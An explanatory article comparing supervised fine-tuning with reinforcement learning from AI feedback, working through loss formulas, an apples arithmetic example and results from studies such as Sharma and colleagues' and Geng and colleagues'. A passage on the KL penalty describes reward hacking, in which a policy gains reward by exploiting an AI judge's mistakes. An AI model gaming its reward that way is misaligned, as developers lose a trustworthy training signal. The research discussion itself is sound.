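# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from AI feedback compared as training signals

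## How a model learns from demonstrations and from an AI judge

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) are two ways to train a language model after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection. In SFT, developers train the model to reproduce example answers to prompts, known as demonstrations. In RLAIF, the model writes answers, a second AI model (the judge) compares or scores them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. Most RLAIF pipelines begin with a round of SFT, so the practical question is usually what a judge adds to a model already trained on good demonstrations.

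A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for readers from statistics:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

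Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and θ denotes the model's parameters. For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, which reinforcement learning (RL) researchers call the policy. Both kinds of training move probability from some answers to others, but they use different signals to determine which answers gain probability.

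### Copying an answer

SFT keeps the loss from pretraining and changes the data. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration:

L_SFT = −E log π_θ(y | x)

where E is the average over the dataset. Because the log of a product is a sum of logs, the loss breaks up into one penalty per token. A token that the model had given a probability of 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69 and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. The decisive number in a calculation and the comma after it count by the same rule.

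The teacher, who writes the demonstrations, can be a person or a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude as teachers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, liken SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system copies an expert's actions without receiving a reward. A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that a mistake during use can put the model in a position that no demonstration covered, because in training it predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens, never from its own.

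### Learning from a judge

In RLAIF, the SFT model usually samples two answers to each prompt, and the judge picks the better one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. They prompted it with instructions, the text at issue and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. They then took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its next token and rescaled them to sum to one, which yields a graded preference such as 0.6 to 0.4. Language models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Having the judge write out its reasoning before it chose brought its preferences closer to human ones.

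The next step fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). What ties these numbers to the judge's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The preferred answer is y_w, the other is y_l, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log of this probability over all the judged pairs. If the label is graded, such as a preference of 0.6 to 0.4, the best fit is a score difference of about 0.4. Only differences between scores matter, as Liu and colleagues point out, because adding 100 to every score would change no prediction.

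A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before RL began. As the policy changes during training, its new answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. Their alternative, direct-RLAIF, drops the reward model and has the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. On summarisation, human raters preferred direct-RLAIF's output 60% of the time over that of a policy trained using a reward model and a judge of the same size.

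Whichever way the score arrives, the policy then trains to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. In the second, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before RL, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. This divergence is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers that the policy writes. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

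This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 1, the better-scored answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a small difference in score therefore makes the model almost certain to choose the higher-scored answer over the other, even when the difference comes from the judge's mistakes. This allows reward hacking, in which the model gains reward by exploiting those mistakes.

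No one can compute that solution directly for a real model, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Training approaches it in small steps. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, reduces the policy-gradient update to one line, here written for a whole answer:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

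Δθ is the change to the parameters, ∝ means "proportional to", and ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled answer y more likely. A, the advantage, measures how much better or worse that answer was than expected for the prompt x. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Raw rewards from a few sampled answers are noisy, so most algorithms subtract a baseline, often the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, to get the advantage A. Suppose a judge gives two answers 8 and 5 out of 10. If each score serves as the other's baseline, the advantages are +3 and −3, so training makes the second answer less likely even though it was passable. Two common algorithms in the literature are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO uses an additional network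 to estimate the baseline at each token and limits how much one update can change the model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average and spread.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the sum over all answers cancels, and what remains is a loss on preference pairs:

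L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The symbols are as before, except that E is now the average over preference pairs. Each log ratio measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the frozen copy does, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the most weight. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, and Lambert notes that in practice both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Probability then shifts to answers that are in neither the preferred nor the rejected data.

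Papers also differ on whether training with DPO counts as RL. Sharma and colleagues call their pipeline RLAIF, though it uses DPO on a fixed set of pairs, each with one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model. Jiang and colleagues use the name RL only for training in which the model keeps generating new answers. Results from training on fixed pairs may not hold for training on newly generated answers, or the reverse.

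### One prompt, worked through

Take a problem from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*: Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 to a friend, and the model must say how many she has now. Let the demonstration be "Alice has 4 apples, because 3 + 2 − 1 = 4." The policy samples two answers, "Alice has 4 apples." and "Alice has 5 apples.", and the judge prefers the one with 4. Suppose that after the words "Alice has" the model gives 50% to "4", 30% to "5" and 10% each to "6" and "3". (These figures are invented, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.)

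A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. A step that makes "4" more likely adds 1 minus its current probability, which is 0.5 here, to the logit of "4" and subtracts every other token's probability from that token's logit. A step that makes a token less likely does the reverse. The table shows the result of one full-size step for three kinds of update.

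| Next token | Before | SFT on the demonstration | Penalty on the "5" answer alone | Preference for "4" over "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 50% | 67% | 69% | 81% |
| "5" | 30% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| "6" | 10% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| "3" | 10% | 7% | 9% | 6% |

SFT lowered the probability of "5" only because probabilities must sum to one. It lowered every alternative, and would have lowered the word "four" too, although "Alice has four apples" is correct. The penalty targeted only "5". Most of the freed probability went to "4" because the model already favoured it. A penalty on its own therefore helps only where the model already favours something better. The preference combines a push up on the preferred answer with a push down on the rejected one. A policy-gradient step on the two answers with advantages of +1 and −1 has exactly this effect, and the first DPO step goes in the same direction.

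The two signals differ later in the answer. After "Alice has 4 apples", the demonstration has a comma and the policy's own answer has a full stop. SFT makes the comma more likely and the full stop less likely, which lowers the probability of a correct answer that nobody marked as wrong. Training on the judge's preference raises the probability of the full stop along with the rest of the winning answer, because the reward applies to the whole answer and simple policy-gradient methods weight each of its tokens equally. The opening words "Alice has" occur in both sampled answers, so the increase from the winning answer and the decrease from the losing one cancel for those words.

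An SFT step would be a policy-gradient step with an advantage of 1 if the policy itself had produced the demonstration. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients, which both contain the term ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x), but y comes from the demonstrations in SFT and from the policy in RL. Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as RL in which an answer gets a reward of 1/π_θ(y | x) if it matches the demonstration exactly and nothing otherwise. A demonstration that the model would write once in a thousand tries thus gets a reward of 1,000. RL with an ordinary reward of 1 would need about a thousand samples to come across that answer, while SFT can teach it at once. The same weighting makes SFT push the model hardest towards the answers it is least likely to write, whether they are good or bad.

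*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends work by Qin and Springenberg. It considers a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference answer and 0 for anything else. Expected reward is then an average over the distribution that produced the data, with each correct answer weighted by u, its probability under the policy divided by its probability under that distribution. Since u is never smaller than 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on expected reward, and the SFT objective is the only part of the bound that training can change. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on an RL objective, but the bound equals the true value only where u equals 1, which means the policy and the source of the data give the correct answer the same probability. The proof also covers only this all-or-nothing reward with a single right answer, whereas an AI judge gives partial credit to many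 different answers.

SFT has no way to penalize a bad answer directly. Zhu and colleagues tested how much that matters, using a verifiable reward of +1 or −1 from a program that checked each answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 7,500 competition problems. One run only rewarded its correct answers, and another only penalized its wrong ones. Before this training, the model solved 63.2% of test problems on the first attempt. Rewarding correct answers raised that to 74.1%, and penalizing wrong ones raised it to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% of full PPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the penalty-only model matched the original model's 96.9%, while the reward-only model solved 91.2%. They suggest that rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on a few of them, while penalizing wrong ones leaves some probability on the other candidates.

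*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the penalty-only result holds just for certain models and that training on only one kind of answer damages reasoning. The update is calculated the same way with an AI judge, but the benchmark gains may well not carry over, because the answer that loses a judged comparison is often a good one, whereas a program that marks "5" wrong is correct.

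### Where the reward comes from

The update rule is the same whatever the source of the score, but results from one kind of reward don't necessarily apply to others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses. In RLAIF, an AI model compares them instead. The term comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which the judge used a list of written principles. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more as of 2026, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise averages out over a large dataset, but the policy learns any bias that all the labels share.

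Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback and human feedback worked about equally well for summarisation. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to its SFT starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy, and the two policies tied when compared directly. On potentially harmful requests, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for SFT alone. The experiments used 2023 models and short tasks. They support using AI judges for similar summaries and dialogue, but they don't show what happens on tasks the judge cannot do well.

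With verifiable rewards, a program replaces the AI judge and either compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Liu and colleagues report that this reward contains little noise, but that on hard problems the policy may seldom produce an answer that receives it. There is also less reason to use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, and Lambert reports that many projects using verifiable rewards have dropped it. In the apples problem, a program that checks the number would give the same reward to "Alice has 4 apples." and to the longer answer that shows its working, whereas a judge might well prefer the longer answer.

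Rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt, fall between verifiable rewards, which a program can check, and rewards that need an AI judge. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest museum exhibits. It requires exactly five artifacts, which a program could almost count, and language that stimulates curiosity, which a judge has to assess. Much of the research on RL since 2025 uses verifiable rewards, and its conclusions apply to AI judges only where they depend on how the policy updates and not on the reward being correct.

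Researchers disagree about how much each signal contributes to a model's improvement. Sharma and colleagues argue that demonstrations from a strong enough teacher provide most of what an AI judge would add. Others argue that a model has to be graded on its own attempts, because demonstrations do not cover the mistakes it will make. Jiang and colleagues think imitation and reward complement each other, because demonstrations supply knowledge the model lacks and reward improves how well it generalises.

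## The view that strong demonstrations are enough

Sharma and colleagues base their case on the fact that a developer who asks GPT-4 which of two answers is better could instead ask it to write an answer. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is a large part of why RLHF collects comparisons. The same isn't true of language models, and some evidence suggests that they write good answers more reliably than they identify them. Comparing can also take more computation than writing, because the judge has to read the prompt and both answers. If the model used as the judge writes better answers than the model that wrote the demonstrations, the direct way to pass on its ability is to have it write the demonstrations instead.

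On this view, the gains that open-source projects reported from AI feedback in 2023 may have come from GPT-4 rather than from reinforcement learning. Popular SFT datasets such as ShareGPT, Alpaca and UltraChat relied on GPT-3.5 for their answers, while the feedback came from GPT-4. A model trained on both therefore learned from GPT-4 only in the feedback stage.

This view can also explain why human feedback has succeeded. People who write demonstrations in bulk may produce short or poorly informed answers, yet prefer long and detailed ones when they compare, so their comparisons contain information that their demonstrations lack. When one AI model both writes the demonstrations and makes the comparisons, much of that difference should disappear.

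### Changing the teacher

To test this, the team kept the prompts fixed and varied the teacher. It took about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, which came with answers by GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) and Claude (claude-v1) answer the same instructions. Newer models have long since surpassed these two teachers, as well as the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models that served as students. The win rates are therefore dated, but the comparison between the two signals may still hold.

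In the full pipeline, 10% of the prompts went to SFT and 90% to feedback. The small share for SFT did little harm, since Llama 7B performed only slightly better with all the demonstrations than with a tenth of them. For each remaining prompt, the judge (GPT-4 or Claude) chose between the teacher's answer and one from the SFT model, and DPO trained the model on those choices. The comparison runs used every prompt for SFT and no feedback.

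The test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that did not overlap with the training prompts. An evaluator model compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, and the trained model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge that supplied the preferences for DPO was always the same model as the evaluator and used the same prompt template. This should favour feedback, because DPO trained the model towards the preferences that the test measured.

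| Demonstrations | Feedback | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Gains of over 10 points, but far less for Llama 7B |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | Matches or beats GPT-3.5 demonstrations plus GPT-4 feedback for every base model |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no gain over GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

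The pattern was the same when Claude filled both roles. Exact figures are available for Mistral 7B, which won 71.1% of comparisons after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and DPO on GPT-4's feedback. An appendix puts the gain from DPO at 14.43 points, which implies a win rate of about 57% before feedback. It also puts SFT on GPT-4's answers about 20 points ahead, but doesn't make clear whether that is ahead of the SFT starting point or of a PPO run that had gained 3.36 points. On either reading, SFT on GPT-4's answers would have beaten DPO on its feedback by roughly 6 to 9 points.

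The team hypothesizes that AI feedback helps when the judge is more capable than the teacher, and that the benefit shrinks as this gap closes. The hypothesis also requires the base model to be good enough to respond to feedback.

### Which answers the judge gets to see

The second condition comes from Llama 7B, which gained little. Its own answers might have been too poor to make informative preference pairs, or the model might have been unable to use the feedback. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues swapped the two models' preference data, training Llama 7B on judgements of Mistral 7B's answers and Mistral 7B on judgements of Llama 7B's.

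| Model trained | Win rate with pairs from Llama 7B | Win rate with pairs from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each win rate has a standard error of between 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the 2.6 points that each model gained from Mistral's answers could easily be chance, but the 23.5-point gap between the two models is too large for that. The team infers that the result depends more on the base model than on whose answers the judge compared, perhaps because DPO can only draw on distinctions that the model already represents internally. But the gap is between final win rates, not gains, and some of it must have existed before any feedback. The swap also changed less than it seems, because the other answer in each pair came from the teacher in the team's pipeline.

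The other half of the explanation comes from a toy bandit problem, which has no prompts. The policy picks one of 100 actions, each representing a complete answer with a fixed true reward. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile of reward, and a weak student mostly picks actions around the 40th. SFT fits a policy to 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For RLAIF, the student produces 500,000 pairs of actions, the true reward determines which action wins each pair, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from these labels. Solving the RL objective exactly, with β = 0.1, then gives the best policy. SFT achieved the higher average reward. Feedback improved the student but left it well short of the teacher, even though the labels contained no mistakes.

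The reason is that the exact solution can only rescale the student's original probabilities. Suppose the student picks a middling action 4% of the time and an excellent one once in ten million times (invented figures). Among the million actions in 500,000 pairs, the excellent one has about a 90% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, the reward model has no comparison from which to learn that it is excellent. Even if the learned reward put it 1 point above the middling action, the resulting factor of about 22,000 would raise its weight only to 0.2%, against 4% for the middling action. SFT on the teacher's actions avoids this problem because the excellent action is in the data.

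Halving β to 0.05 would reverse the order in this example and make the excellent action about 1,200 times as likely as the middling one. But a weaker penalty also amplifies the learned reward's mistakes, which are most likely on actions that were rare in its training data, so the team doesn't regard a lower β as a practical solution.

The same reasoning also limits the case for demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that if the student sometimes picks actions above the 80th percentile, feedback can concentrate probability on them and produce a better policy than copying the teacher's whole spread of good and mediocre actions. Their bandit also labels only actions sampled from the original student and solves for the final policy in one step. An online run samples again after every update, so if the student has moved from the 40th to the 50th percentile, the judge can then compare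 better candidates than before.

The swap result doesn't fit the bandit model well. If poor candidates had held Llama 7B back, better ones from Mistral 7B should have helped it more. Each pair in the experiments also included a teacher's answer, so DPO could raise the probability of answers that the student would hardly ever have written. The bandit is a better model of ordinary RLAIF, in which both candidates come from the student, than of the team's own experiments.

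### How well the comparison holds up

The conference version of the paper drops "reinforcement" and calls the pipeline learning from AI feedback, because nearly all the runs used DPO. Its appendix reports PPO runs on Mistral, starting from SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. The reward model was trained on the same kind of pairs as DPO and agreed with GPT-4 on 84% of the validation pairs. Across five settings, PPO changed the AlpacaEval win rate by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, compared with 14.4 points for DPO.

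Those runs are weak evidence about online RL in general. To save memory, the team used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the network fixed. The team suspects that its limited computing budget explains PPO's poor results. With 805 test instructions, sampling error alone could produce differences of 2 or 3 points between two runs. The largest gain also came from the highest learning rate tried, so a wider search might have found a better setting. DPO had gained four times as much from the same kind of preference data, which suggests that the data could have improved the model more than PPO did.

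The make-up of the pairs also matters. The team put a teacher's answer in each pair because this gave better models than pairs drawn from the student alone, so it could fairly claim to have tested feedback under favourable conditions. But in the run where GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, it had to choose between its own answer and that of a much weaker model. If it usually chose its own, the feedback trained the student towards GPT-4's answers, as demonstrations would have, and it is unsurprising that this added nothing to SFT. GPT-4 might have taught the student more by choosing between two of the student's own attempts, where the differences are smaller and closer to what the student can change, though the team's better results with mixed pairs are some evidence against this.

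In the runs that copied GPT-4, the teacher was also the evaluator, so demonstrations may have had the same kind of advantage that the team says feedback gets when one model is both judge and evaluator. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a teacher that is also the evaluator can distort a result. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate students on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students against one another. Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and the rate the rival judge gives that student.

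With Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score after SFT was 23.6%. At that score, a student that wins half its comparisons on average wins about 62% when its own teacher judges and about 38% when the other teacher does. When Li and colleagues instead trained the students on human-written demonstrations and then used DPO on each model's preferences between sampled answers, the score fell to 5.2%. Training on a model's answers thus biased that model's judgments toward the student much more than training on its preferences did. Style accounts for part of the effect. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove their style but keep their content cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

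The bias is not universal, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none between their students. Its size in Sharma and colleagues' experiments is unknown, because they always compared against text-davinci-003 rather than another model's student. But a lead of 6 to 9 points is small enough that leakage could explain it. The finding that feedback adds little after SFT on GPT-4's answers is more reliable, because both models compared had learned from those answers and any favouritism would have helped both.

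Length may also have raised the copied answers' scores. The instructions for the team's code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Language Models*, specify the original AlpacaEval, not version 2. Li and colleagues credit version 2 with greatly reducing the influence of text length. If GPT-4 wrote longer answers than GPT-3.5, models trained on GPT-4's answers could have won some comparisons on length alone.

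Sharma and colleagues conclude only that replacing people with AI models in the RLHF recipe may be a poor use of those models, for both performance and cost, which is a narrower claim than their abstract might suggest. They warn against extending the result to human feedback, and they expect AI feedback to do well where the candidates include good answers and the labels are reliable. Their experiments measured instruction-following, and they note that developers may want feedback for other purposes, such as safe behaviour. They also collected the teacher data only once because of the cost, so the standard errors reflect the sample of test questions and not how much the results would differ in a second run.

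### Later evidence

No one appears to have repeated the full experiment with current models. The closest is a side experiment in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026). In the paper's main method, a model writes its own questions, answers and grading rubrics, grades the answers, and trains on the best and worst of them with DPO. The AI judge that supplies the reward is therefore the model being trained. In the side experiment, a stronger model took over one job at a time.

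A stronger judge made almost no difference. DPO on the stronger model's answers made the student worse, while SFT on the highest-scored of those answers slightly beat the original method. These results agree with Sharma and colleagues' main point that a strong model can be more useful as a teacher than as a judge. They don't quite show that demonstrations are enough, because a judge had picked the demonstrations. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* also suggests a reason why the better judge helped so little. DPO used only the top and bottom answers, which even a modest judge can usually tell apart. PPO or GRPO would use the whole range of scores, so a better judge should help more.

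Other recent work questions whether a strong teacher has to write complete answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token, based on the probabilities it would have assigned. The student thus learns from the teacher in situations that its own mistakes have created. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) reports that this raised a student's average mathematics score from 24.9% to 36.8%. The score rose to 40.1% when the teacher's signal stopped at a point chosen separately for each answer, so the signal was less useful late in an answer.

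On-policy distillation can also undo what demonstrations have taught. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) applied it to models that handle images and text, starting from a student that had already had SFT on filtered solutions. That student finished 76% of its test solutions. After 150 steps of on-policy distillation, it finished 62%, and its overall score was 5.9 points lower than with SFT alone. Neither experiment directly tests RLAIF, because neither used an AI judge that scores or compares whole answers. They do show that the way a student learns from a teacher can considerably improve or worsen the student's performance, even when the teacher's ability is unchanged.

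### When no stronger teacher exists

All these student models had a better model to copy. A developer training the most capable model in the world doesn't have one, so it can't follow the advice to find a stronger teacher. The advice still applies to most other training. The same company can use its largest model to teach its smaller ones, and an outside developer can copy a model that is ahead of its own if the licence allows it. At the frontier, the question is whether a model can learn from a comparison between two answers when neither is better than what it already writes.

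Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that it can. They took UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-labelled preference pairs, and removed every response from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models, each once with SFT on the preferred answers and once with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

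| Model | Before | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training on the weaker models' answers lowered both students' performance towards that of the weaker models. The same answers helped when each was paired with a worse one, because the student could learn from the difference between them and improve from its own, higher starting point. DPO's gains were small, at 0.6 points for the larger model, but SFT had lowered that model's score by 7.8 points.

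An artificial task makes the mechanism easier to see. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected of imitation. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model began turning almost every word into a heading. The model could learn from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. When the preference was reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

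Geng and colleagues also tested the case closest to a frontier developer's, where the best available answers are the model's own. Training Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers with SFT lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7. Using DPO to train it to prefer those answers over a 3B model's raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3.

The idea also worked at a realistic scale. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, has large models write candidate answers to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o grade them. The grading costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with a 3B model's and the rejected ones with a 1.5B model's, assuming without checking that the larger model's answer was better. The resulting 8B model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks. Only the preference stage went without strong models, since training began from Tülu's existing SFT model. This version also had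 no judge and trained only with DPO on fixed pairs. The result therefore supports comparison as a signal, but it doesn't show how much an AI judge would add or what would happen with online training.

Defenders of demonstrations can reply that a frontier developer can sample many answers from its own model, keep the best and use them for SFT, which gives the student model demonstrations better than its average answer. But someone or something has to identify the best answers. If an AI judge does it, the demonstrations already contain AI feedback, and the remaining question is whether to use the judge's verdicts as a filter or as a reward. Where a program can check answers, the filter may be enough. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT generalised about as well as RL when it received as many rollouts, and that data from a model close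 to the student could beat data from a stronger one.

Lee and colleagues' experiments provide a more direct counterexample to the hypothesis of a capability gap for AI judges. RLAIF improved on the SFT model even when the judge was the same size as the policy, and in one case when the judge was the checkpoint the policy started from.

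## The view that judged attempts teach what demonstrations cannot

When a policy improves using feedback from a judge no stronger than itself, the gain is hard to explain if a judge only passes on a better writer's ability. Researchers who favour feedback on a model's own answers offer several explanations. They argue that a model that imitates demonstrations never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and that learning to recognise good answers can be easier than learning to write them. Training on the model's own answers may also do less damage to its other abilities. No single group makes all of these arguments, and much of the evidence comes from training with human preferences or verifiable rewards rather than an AI judge.

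### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In SFT the model continues the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the loss this mismatch can cause. Suppose a task has T steps, a wrong step adds a loss of at most 1, and the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in situations the expert would have reached.

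*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. In the worst case, the imitator is lost for good after its first mistake. That mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

expected extra cost = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ ε · T(T + 1)/2

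where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The right-hand side is never more than T²ε, which is the bound that Ross and Bagnell proved. With an error rate of 0.1%, the sum is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for one of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the cost. If mistakes never caused further mistakes, the costs would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Something close to this worst case can occur in sequences of outputs, as well as in driving or robotics. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each output from the previous one. By the paper's formula, a learner that errs 0.1% of the time when the previous output is correct makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs when it predicts from its own previous outputs.

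Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached, adds these to the demonstrations and retrains. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If the mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears. Robotics researchers still use DAgger, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

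The argument applies less clearly to text. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that learning to recover from mistakes can explain the value of RL for a language model, because the model cannot delete tokens it has already written. A model that reasons at length can still correct itself later, but a one-sentence summary that opens with an invented fact leaves little room for a correction.

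The quadratic bound also depends on assumptions that don't hold for SFT. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the log loss, which SFT uses, and with a single network for all steps, as in a language model. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent its behaviour, the gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T for a given number of demonstrations. If the whole answer gets one score within a fixed range, the bound doesn't depend on length. Quadratic growth returns if each step has its own parameters.

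These conditions hold only partly for a student that copies a stronger language model. The teacher usually samples its answers, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can again be unavoidable with experts that do this, unless mistakes are recoverable. A small student may also be unable to represent a large teacher's behaviour. In Foster and colleagues' simplified language-generation experiments, performance was largely independent of length, although the pattern was less clear than in their simulated walking task and Atari game.

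Even where errors do compound, the remedy that theory supports is to correct the model at each step. A judge's score for a whole answer doesn't show where the mistake is or what the right token would have been. On-policy distillation gives a signal for every token, so it is closer to DAgger than RLAIF is. Compounding error is therefore a reason to train a model on its own attempts, but not in itself a reason to have a judge score them.

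### A rule that is easier to learn than the answers

Swamy and colleagues start from a puzzle about standard RLHF, which fits a reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons and then uses it to score new answers. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it contains about its source. However many new answers the reward model scores, it adds no human judgements to the data. DPO trains directly on the original comparisons, so by this reasoning it should do at least as well.

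RL on the reward model and DPO on the comparisons provably produce the same policy in an idealised setting, where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

A related proof covers methods that treat each demonstration as the winner and the model's own attempt as the loser, with no judge. The simplest, linear form of such a method has the same average update as SFT. Probabilities must sum to one, so a penalty applied equally to everything the model writes has no effect on average. The model's attempts therefore add something only if training treats the better ones differently from the worse ones.

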